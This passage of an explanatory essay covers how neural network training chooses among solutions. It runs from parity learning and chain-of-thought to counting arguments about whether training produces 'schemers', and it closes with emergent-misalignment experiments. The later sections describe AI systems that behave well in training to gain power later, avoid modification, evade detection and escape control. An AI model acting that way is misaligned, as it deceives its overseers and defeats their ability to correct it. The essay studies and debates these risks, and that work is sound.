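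One criterion for what transformers learn is whether a problem can be expressed in C-RASP, a small formal language. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), earlier experiments found that transformers trained with SGD generalised to longer inputs on problems that meet this criterion, but not on the other problems tested, including some that transformers can express in principle. Researchers don't yet fully know what transformers can express. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) lists as open whether a single-layer transformer can compute parity.

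### How intermediate steps help

Parity becomes much easier if the network can write down intermediate results in a scratchpad, also called a chain of thought. It can compute the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the input is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, sharpness remained low even for inputs of around 300 bits.

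Intermediate answers also make the gradient more informative. Suppose each step's target combines two of the values already available. With 30 bits and up to 29 earlier results, there are at most 1,711 possible pairs, instead of about a billion subsets.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a bound on the error for parity that grows linearly with the number of bits if the network uses a chain of thought, and exponentially if it doesn't. The bound assumes that training finds a solution with weights no larger, and a minimum no sharper, than those of a transformer they constructed by hand. The assumption held in their experiments, but they didn't prove that gradient descent always finds such a solution.

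The benefit comes largely from the extra targets during training, and the trained network may not need to write anything down. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers trained with a chain computed parity perfectly at every length tested from 8 to 256, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Other transformers, which never wrote a chain but were trained with the running parity as a target, solved the task in 15 of 18 runs.

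Training can also remove the worked steps gradually. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the parity of an unknown subset from worked steps and then, as training removes those steps one by one, learn to give the answer directly. The transformer's activation function alternates between 0 and 1 on successive whole numbers, which provides an important part of the solution. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses several layers and removes the steps in larger groups, so that each layer takes over one level of the calculation. In both cases, training reaches a network that computes the parity of an unknown subset in a single pass. Training on the final answers alone is not expected to find such a network.

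Training may not need worked steps either. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the network learns increasingly long parities in stages and develops its own intermediate representations. The supporting theory assumes that the network learns each stage's parity perfectly before the next stage begins. Worked steps are also not always enough. In the experiments of *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), the gradient vanished when a one-layer transformer was trained directly on the steps. Starting from weights trained on a related, easier task avoided this.

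### SGD as a universal learner

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. An algorithm is efficient if its running time and the number of examples it uses grow no faster than a power of the input size. Parities meet this condition because an algorithm can learn them by solving linear equations, so the theorem seems to contradict the parity barrier.

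The proof uses a network designed to work like a computer. Some parts carry out fixed calculations, and their design prevents SGD from altering them. Other parts serve as memory, and SGD changes their weights in a controlled way as each example arrives. Together, these parts can store the examples and run any efficient learning algorithm on them. SGD makes no update when the network already answers an example correctly, so the network would store only a biased selection of the data. Abbe and Sandon solve this by adding random bits to the inputs. The architecture and starting weights can't depend on the function to be learned, since otherwise the network could be built to compute that function before training.

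The theorem is compatible with the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues because that argument concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs. The gradient from a single example can contain the whole example, including its label, and a network designed to save that information can do so before the next example arrives. Averaging over many examples mixes their contributions and leaves almost no information about the target.

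Abbe and Sandon proved that averaging can prevent gradient descent from learning parities. If every step uses the full average gradient, with a minute amount of random noise, gradient descent can't learn them from any starting point, even in a specially built network. For n bits, if n is large enough, its accuracy stays within 2^(−n/10) of guessing unless it takes at least 2^(n/10) steps, which would be about 10^30 steps for 1,000 bits. Their general bound weakens as the batch gets smaller and rules out nothing for batches of one example.

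The theorem rules out only the claim that there is some efficiently learnable function that SGD can never find, whatever the network and starting weights. Ordinary networks start from random weights and have no parts designed to store examples. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that SGD fails in such networks too if the target has almost no correlation with the functions that random networks compute. They also proved that, under certain conditions, SGD fails on parities if enough noise is added to the starting weights and the updates.

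### What the four views predict

If architecture explains where training ends, networks that compute parity or carry traces of memorised noise should be rare because they occupy little of weight space. For parity, the evidence from random transformers supports this, since they practically never compute it. But a one-line program can compute parity, so a short description doesn't guarantee a large volume in weight space. This is consistent with the complexity bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which only sets an upper limit on P(f). The architectural explanation makes no prediction about the two starts used by Liu and colleagues, since both have the same prior over functions.

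If the degeneracy view is right, training will avoid the sharp regions Hahn and Rofin describe. The bad solutions of Liu and colleagues would probably also have higher learning coefficients than the good ones, and one could check this with the sampler of Lau and colleagues. Parity, however, is a problem for the assumption that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. For 30 bits, the network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has 9,601 weights, so its learning coefficient is at most about 4,800. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats per example. By the free-energy formula, ignoring constants, about 78,000 examples are enough to make a network that computes the right parity more probable than one that guesses. A Bayesian learner would then find the parity, while SGD could still be doing no better than chance after many more examples.

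If the path of gradient descent determines the outcome, the starting point and the sequence of targets should matter, as they do in the experiments with random labels and with intermediate steps. But the theorems about margins and norms don't predict the parity barrier, because they only describe which solution training approaches when it fits the data.

On the fourth view, parity is hard to learn because random bits vary equally in all directions and the answer is uncorrelated with every smaller group of relevant bits, so the network has nothing easy to learn first. Intermediate targets give it something easy. This view has more trouble explaining the result of Liu and colleagues, because the same images and labels led to test accuracies almost 29 points apart. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks that had first learned random labels soon rejoined the others. Both findings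 can be right if the networks' predictions converge on the training images but not on new ones, or if regularisation in the training recipes of Mao and colleagues erased the effect of the starting point.

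## What follows for arguments that count possible AI systems

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, both networks fitted every training image, and the difference between them appeared only on new images. Some researchers fear a more dangerous version of this in advanced AI, in which a system does well throughout training because it has worked out that doing so serves some other goal, and then acts on that goal later. Their argument that training is likely to produce such a system rests partly on counting possible systems.

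### The argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a system has to understand that it is in training. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, meaning the period over which training rewards its behaviour. Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of system that would earn a high reward:

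- a system whose goal is to collect gold coins during the episode
- a system whose goal is something else that almost always goes along with collecting them
- a system whose goal is the reward itself
- a schemer, whose goal might be paperclips, staples or happiness over all time

The first three kinds of system need fairly specific goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins now, avoiding modification and acting freely later may serve almost any such goal. In this sense, there are more possible schemers than other systems that do well in training. If nothing else favours the others, training should produce a schemer.

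Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. During training, a schemer behaves exactly like a system with the intended goal, so only the inductive bias can determine which of the two training finds.

In the first, the outcome depends heavily on the path of training. A network starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as a faulty detector of gold coins. Correcting them takes many small changes, each with less benefit than the last. But extending a rough goal into the indefinite future takes a single short change, which improves performance at once because the system then uses all its information about training to do well.

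In the second possibility, all runs end at much the same solution, and the important quantities are the information needed to specify that solution in the weights and the computation it needs. Hubinger leans slightly towards this possibility, partly because of Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling.

### How much weight its proponents give it

Carlsmith roughly estimates a 25 percent probability of scheming for a system that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people, if developers train it with ordinary methods. This estimate is an overall judgement, not the result of a count. Carlsmith doubts that we can conclude that training will probably produce a schemer from the fact that there are more of them among possible systems, because training may favour one kind of system over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese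 restaurants for every Mexican one and we don't know which food Bob prefers, we can infer little from the ratio about where he ate.

Carlsmith is persuaded by the version called the "hazy counting argument". He reasons that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Hubinger is more confident of the conclusion, but says researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well.

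Training may easily overcome even a huge ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may take more than a million steps. The free-energy formula gives a similar result for a Bayesian learner. Since 2^100 is about e^69, if a schemer's loss were higher by only 0.00007 nats per example, a million training examples would cancel its whole advantage.

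Carlsmith thinks scheming probably takes some extra computation, because a schemer has to avoid detection and check whether the time has come to act. But if a schemer still performs exactly as well as the alternative, training for more steps or on more data doesn't select against it, and the original ratio doesn't change.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can give almost any answers to new inputs. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by that reasoning training should find one that overfits. Nora Belrose also worked on the studies of local volume and the training Jacobian.

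One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 examples. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the test problems right was too small for the software to calculate, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating all six faces of a die as equally likely works, but treating all its resting orientations as equally likely would predict that dice often balance on a corner.

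They also reject the hazy version, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit too. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

### Counting weight settings or programs

The objection works against a count of functions, but Hubinger and others defend a different count in the discussion under the essay. Training searches weight space, where simple functions take up more room than complicated ones, as the experiments with random networks showed. Simple functions also take up more room in the space of computer programs, because a short program leaves more bits free to take any value.

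Suppose a program is a random string of 20,000 bits, and the computer ignores any bits after the program's end. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, the other 19,000 can be anything, so 2^19,000 strings add correctly. A table of the 992 training sums takes about 14,173 bits, so only 2^5,827 strings begin with that table. This count correctly predicts that the result is addition rather than the table.

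Defenders of the argument think the same count favours schemers. If almost any long-term goal leads to good behaviour in training, the bits that specify a schemer's goal can take almost any values, while a system with the intended goal needs particular ones. With 50 such bits, schemers are up to 2^50, or about 10^15, times as common as systems with the intended goal.

Carlsmith also arrives at 50 bits but draws the opposite conclusion. A system with 2^50 concepts could give each one a 50-bit label and use one of these labels to specify its goal. Schemers also have to understand the intended goal, so a simpler goal saves them only part of the label. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most 50 weights out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith considers this negligible and expects a schemer's extra computation to outweigh the saving.

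The two conclusions differ because they depend on different assumptions about how simplicity matters. If a simple goal helps only by freeing weights for other uses, a difference of 50 bits has little effect. But if each extra bit halves the probability of a solution, 50 extra bits make it about 10^15 times less likely. The bound of Dingle, Camargo and Louis doesn't show which assumption is right, because it gives only an upper limit on the probability.

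Success at addition doesn't settle whether training would produce a schemer either, because the training data rule out alternatives to addition much more strongly. A function that adds correctly for only 90 percent of pairs fits 992 random examples with probability 0.9^992, or about 4 × 10^-46. To end up more probable than addition, it would have to start out more than 10^45 times as common. A schemer, by definition, behaves well in training, so further examples of the same kind don't rule it out. Unless scheming lowers performance somewhat, whether training produces a schemer or a system that doesn't scheme depends entirely on the inductive bias.

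Belrose and Pope are right that weighting all functions equally fails, but a system's accuracy on inputs similar to its training data is weak evidence about what it would do the first time it had a real chance to escape control.

### Which measure applies to goals

The arguments count different things and weight them differently.

| What is counted | Weighting | What it implies | Evidence for the weighting |
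|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Equal | Networks almost never generalise | Contradicted by experiment |
| Weight settings | By the distribution of initial weights | Simple functions are common | Random networks, mostly small |
| Programs | Half as much for each extra bit | Short programs are common | An analogy with neural networks |
| Goals | Equal | Most systems that do well are schemers | None |
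| Carlsmith's four kinds of system | Equal | One in four is a schemer | None |

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. The chord is longer than a side of the triangle with probability 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability is undefined until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

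One commenter replies that goals friendly to humans would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure. The essay's author responds that evolution produced legs, even though perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. By analogy, a small share is weak evidence about what a strong selection process will produce. The commenter still has a point, because not knowing the measure is no reason to think that it favours the intended goal. The essay's author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

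Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. The program argument assumes that a network has a separate place for its goal, which could hold one goal as easily as another. Belrose and Pope expect networks to learn many habits that depend on context, which people may then summarise as a goal. In that case, there might be no free bits to encode an arbitrary goal. This is a plausible objection to the figure of 2^50, but it doesn't show that the habits would produce the intended behaviour in new situations.

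Experiments with small agents provide a little direct evidence. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay cites a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. Another commenter replies that the agent was far too simple to scheme. Most goals would not lead such an agent to behave well in training, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it.

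### Narrow and general misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment have compared two solutions that fit the same training data but behave differently elsewhere. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the first results came out found the effect highly unexpected. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change to the model can cause it, using rank-one LoRA adapters on only nine layers of a model with 14 billion weights.

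In a research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and their colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40 percent of questions on other subjects. The researchers asked why the model didn't learn only to give bad medical advice.

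Adding good advice on other subjects didn't solve the problem. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share was a twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

To get the narrow solution, the team had to penalise changes in behaviour outside medicine. They did this by adding to the training loss the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on advice about other subjects. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

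They trained narrow and general versions of three changes to one layer of the model: a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's internal values), a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. They then compared the versions in three ways.

1. *Efficiency.* They scaled each change up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and usually needed a smaller norm to do so.
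2. *Stability.* They replaced the trained numbers x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. For every noise level ε, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.
3. *Further training.* They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The steering vector and the adapters both moved back to the general solution.

These results fit the second and third views, in which training favours solutions that tolerate changes to the weights or have a small norm. But the two measures may overlap. If the noise is scaled to the length of x, as the formula suggests, a solution with a larger norm receives more noise in absolute terms.

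The general solution also fitted the training data better, so the experiment doesn't isolate a preference between equally good fits. In a comment under the research update, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow solution fits worse because it has to recognise medical questions, and occasionally missing one greatly increases the loss. For example, giving the expected token a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 50 percent adds 6.2 nats to the loss on that token. A commenter doubts this explanation, because language models recognise medical questions easily. Another suggests that a change of personality is easier to learn than a rule that depends on the input.

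Weighting all behaviours equally would not predict any of these results. For ten subjects outside medicine, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of good and bad advice, all of which fit the medical data. Bad advice on every subject is one of these combinations, yet something close to it emerged repeatedly in different models trained on different kinds of harmful data. Training evidently gives more weight to rules without exceptions. The weighting also depends on pretraining, which had apparently left the model with an efficient representation of general misalignment. Turner, Soligo and their colleagues do not know why the model had one.

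The implications for scheming are less clear. A schemer behaves well under some conditions and badly under others, which makes it look like the narrow solution that training avoids. Belrose and Pope make a similar argument based on networks' tendency to learn functions that change gradually. But a schemer in Hubinger's sense has one goal in all situations and works out from it when to behave well, rather than storing a rule such as "behave well during training". Its conditional behaviour might therefore come from an unconditional goal. The experiment didn't include any solution of that kind.

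### Behaviour far from the training data

Most of the evidence about volume in weight space comes from small image classifiers and networks with a few binary inputs. Scherlis and Belrose estimated local volume for networks with between 4,810 and 31 million weights. A count of weight settings predicts the outcome of training only if the probability that training ends in a region is roughly proportional to the region's volume. The sampling tests on images give mixed support for this proportionality, and the binary perceptron shows that it can fail completely.

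Scheming also concerns the behaviour that training data constrain least. The training Jacobian experiment suggests that behaviour far from the data may depend on starting weights that training barely changes. In a fine-tuned language model, those starting weights come from pretraining, not from the random distribution used in most estimates of volume.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that measuring local volume will eventually help detect scheming or hidden backdoors, though they call these uses speculative. The smaller volume of their poisoned network is encouraging, but the method treats two neighbouring networks as equivalent if they differ only on inputs outside its sample.
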